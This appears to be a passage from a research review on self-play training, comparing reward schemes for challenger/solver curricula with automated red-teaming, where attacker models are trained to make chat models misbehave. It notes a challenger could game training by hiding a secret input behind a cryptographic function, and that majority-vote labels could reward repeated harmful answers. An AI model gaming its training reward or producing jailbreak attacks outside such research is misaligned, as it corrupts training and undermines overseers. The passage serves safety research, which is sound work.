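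Because the challenger must supply a working input, a valid pair always has a solution. This requirement excludes impossible questions without any special reward, but it depends on the checker. An early version had a bug that accepted some pairs whose outputs didn't differ. A gpt-4.1-nano solver trained on data from that version scored 80.5% on PySecDB, a test of finding security fixes, compared with 83.2% before training. The solver trained after the correction scored 83.3%. (The faulty version did better on an unrelated test of swapped function names, which Miceli Barone and colleagues do not regard as evidence of skill.)

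Even a question with a known answer can be useless for training. The challenger could write a program that behaves differently on only one secret input and hide that input behind a cryptographic function, much like the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example. The solver would fail every time and learn nothing. Miceli Barone and colleagues suggest asking for a difficulty below 10, so that the challenger no longer gains from making the solver always fail.

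### Difficulty targets in safety training

In safety training, p is the share of responses in which the defender resists an attack. A failure rate of one half is useful in a mathematics curriculum but unacceptable in a deployed chat model, where p should be as close to 1 as possible on every prompt. None of the language-model attackers described in earlier sections earns its highest reward for succeeding half the time.

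The choice between the two rewards matters only when a group contains attacks that succeed more than half the time. Whenever p is at least one half, the target reward equals 2(1 − p). If the defender resists every attack in a group at least half the time, both rewards rank the attacks identically, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor of 2. For attacks that succeed more often than that, the target reward is wrong for safety, because an attack that always succeeds exposes the most serious weakness but would receive no reward.

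In reasoning, such a low score for p = 0 makes sense because the question may be impossible. In safety training, however, a chat model can nearly always refuse, so training can usually fix the problem when an attack works every time. The safety equivalent of an impossible question is a prompt with the wrong label, such as a harmless request that the judge treats as harmful. The faithfulness checks in Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO guard against attackers that change the request, but they can't correct errors already in the data.

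The variance argument does apply to choosing the defender's training data, because a defender trained with GRPO on pass-or-fail rewards gets no signal from an attack that always succeeds. One could therefore reward the attacker for every success but train the defender mainly on prompts it sometimes resists. For attacks that always succeed, DPO or supervised training could supply the refusal that the defender never produces itself. This combination is untested in the systems described here, and it would take more compute, since R-Zero needs ten answers per question to estimate p.

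R-Zero labels questions by majority vote among the solver's own answers, a method that can't safely be carried over to safety training. If a defender gave the same harmful answer ten times, the vote would reward it. Safety training needs a judge separate from the attacker and defender. It also needs a fixed set of test attacks, because success against the current challenger is a poor measure of progress. In R-Diverse, the solver kept getting about half of the new questions right while its benchmark scores rose.

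R-Diverse's diagnosis may help with attackers whose attacks become less varied. Tava's ADR compares attacks from the same update, so it would not detect an attacker that repeated the same varied set at every update. TriPlay-RL's penalty does compare new attacks with earlier successful ones, but it compares their wording and embeddings, and removing it reduced diversity only slightly. A measure based on how an attack works might do better. Translating questions into code is a convenient way to get such a measure for mathematics, but Li and colleagues warn that it may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise, which probably include persuading a chat model to misbehave.
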